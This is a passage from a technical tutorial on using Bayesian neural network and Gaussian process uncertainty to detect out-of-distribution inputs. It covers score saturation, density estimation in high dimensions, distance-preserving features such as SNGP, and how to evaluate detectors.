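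The ensemble variance is wrong by the same factor, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, at every input, so the detector ranks inputs exactly as the true posterior would and has the same AUROC. Only the threshold is wrong, and setting $\alpha=\tau$ corrects it. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear networks, where the initial scale may change the ranking too. Young describes practical ensembles as falling somewhere between the two results, which is plausible, but neither theorem proves it for a deep network trained on a fixed dataset.

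### Large disagreement can leave the probabilities unchanged

Even with perfect posterior samples, the choice of score can hide disagreement between them, because a classifier's probabilities saturate. For example, logits of 5 and 50 give probabilities of 0.993 and almost exactly 1. The table compares this pair with two others.

| Logits of the two networks | Variance of the logits | Variance of the probabilities | Mutual information (nats) |
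|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.328 |
| 5 and 50 | 506 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| −5 and 50 | 756 | 0.247 | 0.673 |

Once the probabilities saturate, they show only whether the sampled classifiers disagree about the predicted class. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that saturation is one reason their BNNs' predictive performance hardly changed with the prior variance. With a large prior variance, nearly every sampled classifier is already very confident, so larger weights barely change its probabilities. Someone who tunes the prior by predictive performance could therefore miss a large change in the logits.

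One response is to compute the score from the logits. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, introduced scores based on the average logits of the sampled networks. With at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the Bayesian methods they tested outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones. However, an average logit does not measure disagreement between networks, because two logits of 27.5 have the same average as logits of 5 and 50. The variance of the logits, the alternative from the previous section, measures it. With several classes, the builder should first subtract each network's mean logit, because adding a constant to all of one network's logits can change the variance across networks without changing any probability.

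Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, stay with probabilities and reweight them. If class $k$ has average probability $\mu_k$ across the sampled networks, its variance cannot exceed $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, which vanishes as $\mu_k$ approaches 0 or 1, however much the logits vary. They therefore divide by the average probability:

$$C_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k},\qquad \sum_k C_k\approx I.$$

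The sum comes from a second-order approximation to the mutual information, and its separate terms indicate which classes the networks disagree about. The table compares the scores by their average AUROC over five runs on two tasks. In one, networks trained on clothing images had to detect Japanese characters from KMNIST. In the other, networks trained on intensive-care records had to detect the records of newborns.

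| Score | Clothing against characters | Intensive care against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Sum of the variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of $C_k$ | 0.735 | 0.815 |

Scores based on disagreement clearly beat confidence on both tasks. The differences among the disagreement scores are small, and on the medical task the gap between the top two is within the variation between runs. The choice of approximation mattered more than the choice among these scores. When Toure and Stephens replaced their variational posterior with a deep ensemble on the medical records, the three disagreement scores fell to between 0.750 and 0.753.

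Dividing by $\mu_k$ helps compare rare classes with common ones, but it does not restore the uncertainty that saturation removed. For logits of 5 and 50, the sum of $C_k$ is about 0.0017, which is even lower than the mutual information.

### An OOD benchmark cannot tell which approximation is closest

A higher AUROC would be evidence of a better approximation only if we knew that the exact posterior had a high AUROC, and D'Angelo and Henning dispute that it does. In the simplified two-ring problem, the exact variance under a one-layer ReLU prior was only about 0.05 at the empty centre. An approximation that left the variance at 1 would be a far better detector there, but would overstate the exact variance by a factor of about 20. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that a poor prior and poor inference could combine to give useful uncertainty that has little to do with the exact posterior. Someone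 who only needs a working detector may not care, but they can't then use theorems about the exact posterior to justify it.

Other indirect tests have the same weakness. Toure and Stephens randomly changed some training labels, then divided the percentage rise in the epistemic score by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score, treating a ratio of zero as ideal. The ratio was below 0.05 for variational networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but between 0.74 and 1.97 when only the last layer on top of a frozen, pre-trained network was Bayesian. The higher ratios need not mean that last-layer methods approximate the posterior badly, because exact inference can also give a ratio well above zero. In GP regression with one training point and a prior variance of 1, doubling the noise variance from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the posterior variance at that point by 96%, a ratio of 0.96.

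Grünefeld and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing their score directly with HMC. Let $g$ be the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to the weights, evaluated at the trained weights. For small changes in the weights, the variance of the probability is approximately $g^\top S g$, where $S$ is the posterior covariance. They replace $S$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Computing this requires only one trained network and no sampling.

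The Spearman correlation between $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and the HMC variance, which is 1 when both rank inputs identically, was 0.99 on a two-class problem with a linear boundary, 0.68 on one with a checkerboard-like pattern (XOR) and 0.44 on one with concentric rings. On three problems with more classes, it was between 0.91 and 0.97. In a separate series of experiments on rings, it dipped for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. With mean-field inference as the reference, the correlation stayed above 0.96 up to about 100 million weights. This is weaker evidence because both methods treat the weights as independent, so they could agree and still miss the same uncertainty.

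A linear classifier can have high epistemic uncertainty far from its average boundary. Grünefeld and colleagues say it cannot, however unfamiliar the input, when they explain why they reject OOD tests. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, and its weights have mean $(2,0)$ and variances of 0.01 and 1. The input $(1000,3000)$ is 1,000 units from the average boundary, but about a quarter of the sampled classifiers put it in the other class because their boundaries are tilted. The variance of the probability is 0.19, out of a possible 0.25. The gradient score there is practically zero, because the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$ and the average classifier's logit is 2,000. The broader point Grünefeld and colleagues make still holds, since the two constant functions from the first section show that distance alone does not create disagreement. But a close match with HMC near the data does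 not carry over to distant inputs.

A builder can make the same comparison on a problem small enough for HMC, with two or three input variables, the intended activation and weight prior, and a deliberate gap in the training data. The comparison should include inputs in the gap and well beyond the data. It should cover the score's values as well as the ranking, because an approximation could rank inputs correctly with variances 100 times too small, and every input would then fall below a threshold chosen for the exact posterior. If the approximation fails on the small problem, that is a good reason not to rely on the exact posterior's guarantees, though success would not prove that it works at full size.

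## Judge whether the argument survives high-dimensional inputs

The variance bounds for a GP with an RBF kernel hold for any number of input dimensions, so they apply to an MNIST image, which has 784. But with that many dimensions, the density and distances the argument relies on may no longer distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Density estimates need too many points

A kernel density estimate (KDE) averages bumps of width $h$ around the training points. Wide bumps blur the density, which adds a squared bias proportional to $h^4$ if the density has bounded second derivatives. Narrow bumps cover few points, which adds a variance proportional to $1/(nh^d)$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. The best compromise has $h$ proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and the squared error then falls in proportion to

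$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* derive this rate and give a matching lower bound, so no other estimator has a faster rate over all densities this smooth. In 24 dimensions, the rate is only $n^{-1/7}$ (Shalizi, 2024, *Estimating Distributions and Densities*). The last column below shows how far the rate falls as the sample grows from one point to 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set.

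| Dimensions | Factor of extra data needed to halve the error | $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ at $n=60{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 128 | 0.21 |
| 784 | $2\times10^{59}$ | 0.95 |

Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation expresses the same problem in sample sizes. The task is to estimate a standard Gaussian density at its peak, using Gaussian bumps of the best width, with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. This takes 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. These figures can be checked by minimising the exact relative error over $h$:

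$$\Big[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\Big]^2+\frac1n\Big[\big(h^2(2+h^2)\big)^{-d/2}-(1+h^2)^{-d}\Big].$$

With 60,000 points, the best width meets the target in eight dimensions but not in nine. The target is lenient, since it allows a typical error of about 30%. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* finds that criteria based on absolute error require substantially fewer points.

A detector may not need the exact density. The Carnegie Mellon University notes also cover estimating a blurred version of the density with a fixed $h$, where the error shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ in any number of dimensions. Similarly, the variance bounds for a GP with a fixed length scale depend on $q(x^*)$, the average of $e^{-\lVert x^*-x_i\rVert^2/l^2}$ over the training points. Each term is between 0 and 1, so for a given input the standard error of $q$ is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, or 0.002 with 60,000 points.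 The builder can therefore estimate $q$ accurately, but $q$ is no use if it is nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Distances become nearly equal

Suppose the 784 inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The difference between two points then has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them has mean $2\times784=1568$ and standard deviation $2\sqrt{2\times784}\approx79$. The distance is about 39.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. 60,000 such points form 1.8 billion pairs, and even the closest pair would be about 34 apart. The table gives the RBF kernel's correlation for a typical pair and for pairs whose squared distance is two standard deviations below or above the mean.

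| Length scale | Closer pair | Typical pair | More distant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 28 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A short length scale makes every new point unrelated to the training data, even one from the training distribution, while a long length scale makes all points almost equally related. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which the relative spread of all pairwise distances tends to zero as long as the logarithm of the sample size grows more slowly than the dimension.

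Pixels in real images depend strongly on one another. If every image showed the same shape at a different angle and brightness, two numbers would determine all 784 pixels. The images would lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, and 60,000 of them could cover it with about 245 values in each direction. With twelve underlying numbers, the same 60,000 images would provide only 2.5 values per direction, which is sparse but still far denser than the coverage for 784 independent inputs.

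*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) advises never ignoring this kind of structure in practice. A standard KDE doesn't handle it correctly because the ordinary density is infinite on a lower-dimensional surface. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) proves that a KDE normalised using the surface's dimension converges to the density on the surface. The RBF variance has no such normalisation, so low intrinsic dimension helps it directly by placing training images closer to new ones. But detection also requires OOD images to be farther from the training images than new in-distribution images are.

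### The SplitMNIST test

D'Angelo and Henning tested this on SplitMNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). For each pair, they coded the two digits as $-1$ and 1 and fitted an exact GP regression to 1,000 training images. They then measured how well the posterior standard deviation separated test images of that pair from two sets of OOD images, the other eight digits and FashionMNIST clothing. Since the inference was exact, differences between the results come from the kernels.

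Their cosine kernels contain an RBF term with length scale $\sqrt{784}/\sigma_w$, so the table lists them with the RBF kernels, ordered by length scale. The figures are averages over the five pairs.

| Kernel | Length scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2=100$ | 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
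| RBF | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2=10$ | 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2=1$ | 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU, one layer | – | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one layer | – | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

On clothing, the ReLU kernel scored 0.995, higher than the RBF kernel, even though the RBF kernel has the best theoretical argument and the ReLU kernel's uncertainty does not track distance. On the other digits, the differences are too small to rank the kernels, because the results varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between pairs.

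The order of the clothing results is also hard to reconcile with the density argument. A KDE becomes exact as the data grow and the length scale shrinks to zero, but here the AUROC rises with every increase in length scale. At a length scale of 28, any two images have a correlation of at least 0.61 under the RBF term, so the kernel is too flat to measure local density.

D'Angelo and Henning did not investigate why the flatter kernels did so well on clothing. The reason may be that clothing often fills the edges of the frame, which digits leave dark, so the prior uncertainty about those pixels remains, as it did with the noisy border pixels. This would also explain why the same kernels did much worse on other digits, which use roughly the same pixels as the training digits. If this explanation is right, the result would not carry over to OOD images that stay within the area where digits are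 drawn.

### Why no length scale worked for every image

D'Angelo and Henning examined the RBF kernel with $l=5$ by plotting its uncertainty on flat slices through the 784-dimensional image space. Some OOD images were closer to the training images than some ordinary test digits were, so no length scale can give those digits low uncertainty and those OOD images high uncertainty.

This can happen when a digit is shifted sideways. Suppose a digit consists of 100 white pixels on a black background, and the shift is large enough that the old and new strokes don't overlap. The two images then differ in 200 pixels, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$. An all-black image differs from the original in 100 pixels, so its distance is 10. The black image is closer to the original than the shifted copy is whenever the original and the copy share fewer than half their white pixels, which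 can happen with a shift of two or three pixels if the strokes are thin.

The next table gives the posterior variance when the original digit is the only training image and the noise variance is 0.02.

| Length scale | Shifted digit | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

At every length scale, a detector that accepts the shifted digit also accepts the black image. Adding training images with digits in other positions would help here, but the training set would also have to cover other variations, such as slant and stroke width, and all their combinations.

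On the slices D'Angelo and Henning plotted, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty was not always lowest at the training images, and the images where it was lowest barely looked like digits. One test digit had much higher uncertainty than one of the clothing images. This can happen even with an AUROC of 0.995, which allows one in 200 such pairs to be in the wrong order.

### A test with a known density

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) give evidence for the density argument in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*. They generated images from a known density so they could compare it directly with the uncertainty. Each image had four pixels, with values drawn independently from the density $6x(1-x)$ between 0 and 1. They trained a BNN on 5,000 of these images using mean-field variational inference, then measured the spread of its predictions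 on 3,000 images from an even grid over all possible pixel values. On average, the spread was lower where the density was higher, and they describe the relationship as approximately inverse.

This does not contradict the SplitMNIST results, because 5,000 points can cover a four-dimensional input space reasonably well. It is also a weak test of the density argument, even in four dimensions, because the density has a single peak at the centre of the pixel space and falls to zero at the edges. Any uncertainty that grows outwards from the centre will therefore appear to follow the density.

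Bayesian linear regression has exactly this kind of uncertainty. Here the labels were a linear function of the pixels plus noise, so a linear model would have fitted them well. With 5,000 images and a weak prior, the variance of its prediction at $x$ would be approximately proportional to

$$1+\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{0.05},$$

where $c$ is the centre and 0.05 is the variance of each pixel. This is 1 at the centre and 21 at a corner. Linear regression would therefore pass the test, although its uncertainty cannot rise in a gap between clusters. A density with an empty region in the middle would have separated the two explanations.

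Ancell and colleagues also trained BNNs on synthetic 40-by-40 images, giving each network 1,600 inputs. The images contained noise and, in half the cases, a bright spot whose strength the network had to predict. They set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary validation images. With more training images, the networks got better at both detecting OOD images and making accurate predictions, so there was no trade-off between the two in this problem.

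But when Ancell and colleagues replaced the synthetic images with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, many passed undetected. The paper first describes the share flagged as levelling off at 60–70%, then inconsistently interprets this as the share not flagged. On either reading, at least 30% of the photographs passed, although they look nothing like a bright spot on a noisy background. The discriminator of a generative adversarial network, a separate network trained to tell real training images from generated ones, did better on the photographs.

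### Even the exact density can rank inputs wrongly

KDEs are inaccurate in high dimensions, but replacing them with a deep generative model, a neural network trained to model $p(x)$, may not be enough, because even a perfect density can rank inputs wrongly. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet its samples almost never fall near there. Their distance from the origin is about 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at the origin is about $e^{392}$, or $10^{170}$, times that of a typical sample, but the chance of drawing a sample within 20 units of the origin is below $10^{-30}$.

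The RBF variance fails in the same way. The table below assumes 1,000 training points from this Gaussian, $l=28$ and a noise variance of 0.02. The variances come from a high-dimensional approximation. Each row after the first describes inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates.

| New input | Log density relative to a typical training point | Squared distance to a typical training point | Posterior variance |
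|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | +392 | 784 | 0.001 |
| Coordinates with variance 0.5 | +196 | 1,176 | 0.24 |
| Coordinates with variance 1 (in-distribution) | 0 | 1,568 | 0.45 |
| Coordinates with variance 1.5 | −196 | 1,960 | 0.61 |

Either score would easily detect inputs that vary more than the training data, but would rate inputs that vary less as more familiar than the training data. The four kinds of input in this example are well separated, so near-equal distances don't prevent detection. Detection fails for two of them because their scores make them look too familiar.

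*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports this pattern in images. Deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing. The paper's proposed explanation for the SVHN result resembles the second row of the table. The SVHN images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution.

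One response is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This accepts only the typical set, the points whose log density is close to its average under the distribution. For the Gaussian, these points have a squared distance from the origin close to 784. The test would reject the origin, but it would accept $(28,0,\dots,0)$, whose squared distance is exactly 784 even though one coordinate is 28 standard deviations from its mean. D'Angelo and Henning raise the more basic objection that typicality is a property of sets of inputs, so it doesn't directly provide a criterion for a single image.

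Later papers proposed other explanations for the image results. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) found that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, and corrected the score for how well each image compresses. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) concluded that normalizing flows, which model a density through an invertible network, learn local pixel correlations common to many kinds of image instead of the content of the training images. The flows detected out-of-distribution images better when they used features from a pre-trained image network instead of raw pixels.

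Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider estimation error a more plausible cause of these failures than typical sets. If the training distribution can never produce a house number, its true density there is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. This is a good objection to using the Gaussian example as a full account of the SVHN result, because a Gaussian can produce any point. But it does not justify using density in general, because Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can reverse the ranking of two inputs within the support.

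Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) connect the problem to intrinsic dimension in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A model can give simple images a very high density in a region so thin that it has almost no probability. They therefore combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own as OOD detectors. Showing that a BNN's uncertainty follows $p(x)$ is therefore not enough to justify using it as an OOD detector for images.

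### Move the distance into a learned feature space

D'Angelo and Henning suggest that an RBF kernel might work better on images with a distance that reflects image similarity. A common way to obtain one is to pass each image through a neural network $h$ and compute the RBF kernel from its features:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big).$$

Training a network to classify doesn't require it to keep information that doesn't help with the classification, so it can map an OOD input to the same features as a training input, which is called feature collapse. For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, only the first affects the label, and the network learns $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. If $(0,0)$ is a training point with noise variance 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 both there and at $(0,1000)$. The GP in the last layer cannot correct this because its input is the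 same for both points.

To prevent collapse, researchers require the features to preserve input distances up to constant factors:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad L_1>0.$$

The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from changing the features a lot.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this condition in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, which introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). They build $h$ from residual blocks, each of which outputs $x+g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, the triangle inequality implies that the block changes every distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. After $B$ blocks, the limits are

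$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^B,\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^B.$$

Spectral normalisation controls $\alpha$. During training, it rescales any weight matrix whose largest singular value exceeds a chosen limit. This value is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so limiting how much the matrices can stretch vectors also limits how much $g$ can stretch distances.

These constants weaken the earlier guarantee for the RBF variance. In the earlier example with 60,000 training points, OOD inputs had to be at least 4.2 times as far from the training data as in-distribution inputs. If $h$ can distort distances, this ratio has to be multiplied by $L_2/L_1$. For ten residual blocks, this gives:

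| $\alpha$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Ratio of distances required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 250,000 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 | $3\times10^{13}$ |

A real network may distort distances much less than these worst cases, but then the evidence that its detector works comes from measurements, not from the theorem.

### What SNGP proves and assumes

In the SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues also derive the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss when nothing is known about the labels outside the support of the training distribution. For a broad class of loss functions, this prediction uses the true class probabilities inside the support and equal probabilities outside it. If it is unclear whether an input is in the support, the model should average the two predictions, weighted by the probability that the input is inside or outside. This is a good reason to want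 uncertainty to increase with distance from the data, but it does not prove that SNGP's variance gives the right probability.

The distance-preservation theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is below 1 in every block and that every layer of $h$ fits the residual form. Ordinary image networks also have layers that don't fit this form because they shrink the image or reduce the number of features. A continuous map to a lower-dimensional space cannot keep all inputs distinct, so a network that maps 784-pixel images to 128 features cannot satisfy the lower limit over the whole pixel space. It might satisfy the limit on a lower-dimensional set of images, but that would need a separate argument. Practitioners also often allow singular values above 1 in convolutional layers to avoid restricting the network too much, and the theorem may then not apply.

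SNGP also approximates the GP in its last layer, using a finite number of random cosine features and a Laplace approximation. As in the earlier examples, too few features can make the variance too low away from the data, and confidently classified training points reduce the variance very little. In a simplified case with two classes and a prior variance of 1, a single training point with $p=0.99$ lowers the variance at that point only to 0.99, and 100 such points lower it to 0.50. The exact regression bounds therefore do not apply to an SNGP classifier, even if $h$ preserves distances perfectly.

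Other methods change the last layer. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which combines a spectrally normalised residual network with a variational approximation to a GP. *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which doesn't use a GP. After ordinary training, DDU fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the total density of these Gaussians as the OOD score. Using features reduces the dimension of the density problem, but DDU doesn't sample functions from a posterior, so a good result for it would not be evidence that disagreement within a BNN detects OOD inputs.

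### Preserving a poor distance preserves its mistakes

All these methods impose distance preservation on a network that starts from pixels, where Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of similarity. Suppose an OOD image is at distance $a$ from a training image, and an ordinary test image is at a larger distance $b$. If $a/b<L_1/L_2$, then

$$\lVert h(x_{\rm ood})-h(x_{\rm train})\rVert\le L_2a<L_1b\le\lVert h(x_{\rm test})-h(x_{\rm train})\rVert.$$

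The OOD image is therefore still closer in feature space. In the shifted-digit example, the black image was at a distance of 10 and the digit at 14.1, so any feature map with $L_2/L_1$ below 1.41 keeps them in the wrong order. The network can correct the order only if the limits on distortion are loose enough, but loosening them also weakens the distance guarantee.

The lower limit can still be useful. It prevents an input that is very far away in pixel space from having almost the same features as a training image, and it would have made $(0,1000)$ detectable in the two-coordinate example. At more moderate distances, success depends on whether training moves shifted digits closer together without also moving OOD images closer to them, which the distance condition doesn't ensure. Liu et al. and Mukhoti et al. report that SNGP and DDU can compete with deep ensembles on image benchmarks while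 using a single network, so features learned under these constraints can work well in practice. But Li et al. (2025) point out that a classifier's features for OOD and in-distribution images can overlap, and then no score computed from those features can separate the two.

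## Test the detector

The theorems do not cover an ordinary BNN for images, so a claim that one detects unfamiliar images needs to be supported by measurements. Easy OOD images or a weak baseline can make a poor detector look good, so a builder should choose the OOD images and the baseline before computing any scores.

### Choose the test inputs and the rivals

The definition of "out-of-distribution" comes first because it determines what counts as an error. For example, it determines whether a digit detector should accept the photographic negative of a 7.

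The test then needs some OOD inputs that resemble the training data and some that don't. For a digit classifier, letters could be the near set and clothing the far set. Each set should have its own reported result, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. In the SplitMNIST test, seven of the eight kernels scored above 0.97 on clothing, but none reached 0.9 on unseen digits. Neither set should influence the prior variance, the choice of score or the threshold.

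The builder also has to check that the OOD set contains no training classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set contained one. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

Pre-training can inflate a detector's score if it includes the classes used to test the detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. Models pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did much better than others of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already been trained on classes that were supposed to be new to them.

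The test should compare the BNN with a single network of about the same accuracy, because more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors anyway. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of a network's confidence rose almost linearly with its ImageNet accuracy, until accuracy reached about 75% and the pre-training data began to matter more. The test should also include a nearest-neighbour or density score, because the posterior adds nothing to detection if the BNN can't beat that score.

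Raina and Schmah's experiments on small training sets show how much it matters which detector the BNN is compared with. They trained a small image network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, both in the ordinary way and as a BNN from which they drew 500 networks. The table averages the AUROC over four OOD test sets, one of clothing and three of letters and other characters. The plain nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's logits to those of the fifth-nearest training image. The "by class" version also takes into account how much closer the input is to its nearest class than to the others.

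| Training images | Accuracy: single, BNN | Single: entropy | Single: nearest neighbour | Single: nearest neighbour by class | BNN: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2%, 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 88.3%, 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 97.0%, 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.940 | 0.953 |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison because the accuracies are within a point of each other. In that row, the BNN beats the single network's entropy by 0.16 but the by-class nearest-neighbour score by only 0.013. Most of the apparent Bayesian advantage comes from using entropy as the baseline. The training objective also gave the divergence from the prior a tenth of its usual weight, so these results don't describe the posterior under the stated prior.

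On CIFAR-10, again with 5,000 training images, Raina and Schmah started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.687, while the single network's entropy had 0.905. The largest average logit of the sampled networks did best, at 0.926, compared with 0.907 for the single network's largest logit. They attribute the poor result for mutual information to the simple Gaussian prior, since the digit networks had a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. That may be right, but the images, architecture and pre-training also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

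### Count the false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, and that one input in 1,000 is OOD. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags (1.9%) are correct.

Such a detector would look excellent on a benchmark. If both groups have Gaussian scores with the same variance, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9996 under the same assumption. Measuring such a low rate takes many ordinary test inputs. Even 10,000 of them would produce only about 10 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.

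A test report should therefore include the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate alongside the AUROC. Papers often use FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, but Raina and Schmah point out that researchers disagree about which inputs are the positives. Raina and Schmah treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged by a detector that detects 95% of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues treat ordinary inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector also accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs.

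The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose ordinary inputs have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs have Gaussian scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. The AUROC is 0.83. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, the detector has to flag 97% of ordinary inputs. If it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, it misses 33% of OOD inputs.

In use, the builder has to set the threshold from ordinary validation data, because there is no sample of future OOD inputs. It is therefore also worth reporting the detection rate for each OOD set at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

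### Search where the uncertainty is low

However many OOD sets a builder collects, they cover almost none of the possible images. D'Angelo and Henning suggest working in reverse, by sampling inputs about which the BNN is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. They turn the posterior standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ into a probability density over inputs,

$$\tilde p(x)\propto e^{-\sigma(x)/T},$$

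where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the samples favour low uncertainty. With two inputs, rejection sampling is enough. The tester proposes random points in a box and keeps each one with probability $e^{-\sigma(x)/T}$.

In the example of the two concentric rings from the section on architectures, a tester who placed OOD points only outside the outer ring might conclude that the wide ReLU network works. Sampling from regions of low uncertainty would put points in the empty centre, where the variance had fallen to about 0.05, and reveal the failure even if nobody had thought to test there.

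The temperature $T$ strongly affects where the kept points come from. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 in the 5% of the box nearest the data and 1 everywhere else, which is what a good detector should produce. At $T=1$, the value D'Angelo and Henning used, only 11% of the kept points come from the region near the data, because the rest of the box is much larger. At $T=0.1$, the share is 99.8%. For a prior variance of 1, they also mention a density proportional to $1-\sigma(x)^2$, which avoids the problem because it is zero wherever the variance still equals the prior variance.

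They suggest comparing the samples with the training data numerically, using a discrepancy measure, which estimates how far apart two distributions are. This test is stricter than some definitions of OOD require. If 90% of the training inputs are in one cluster and 10% are in another of equal volume, a detector with equally low variance in both will produce equal numbers of samples from each. The discrepancy will be large even though none of the samples is OOD. If the detector should flag inputs farther than $\tau$ from the support, it makes more sense to count the samples farther than $\tau$ from every training point.

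D'Angelo and Henning also tried using the sampling to learn tasks in sequence. They split a one-dimensional regression problem into left and right halves and used a GP with the kernel of a wide cosine network. After fitting the left half, they sampled inputs from the region of low uncertainty, labelled them with the GP's predictions, and added them to the data from the right half. The new fit looked similar to one that used all the original data. They leave open whether a BNN could do this with real-world data.

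With 784 pixels, randomly drawn images would almost never land in a region of low uncertainty. A tester can instead start from any image and adjust its pixels step by step to reduce the uncertainty. For a ReLU network without biases, this can lead to a black image, on which all sampled networks agree exactly. A test with letters and clothing of normal brightness would not reveal this agreement.

A poor detector can also pass the reverse test, for example by reporting low uncertainty on a single training image and flagging everything else. It is therefore still necessary to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs.

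### Uncertainty about the label is a different quantity

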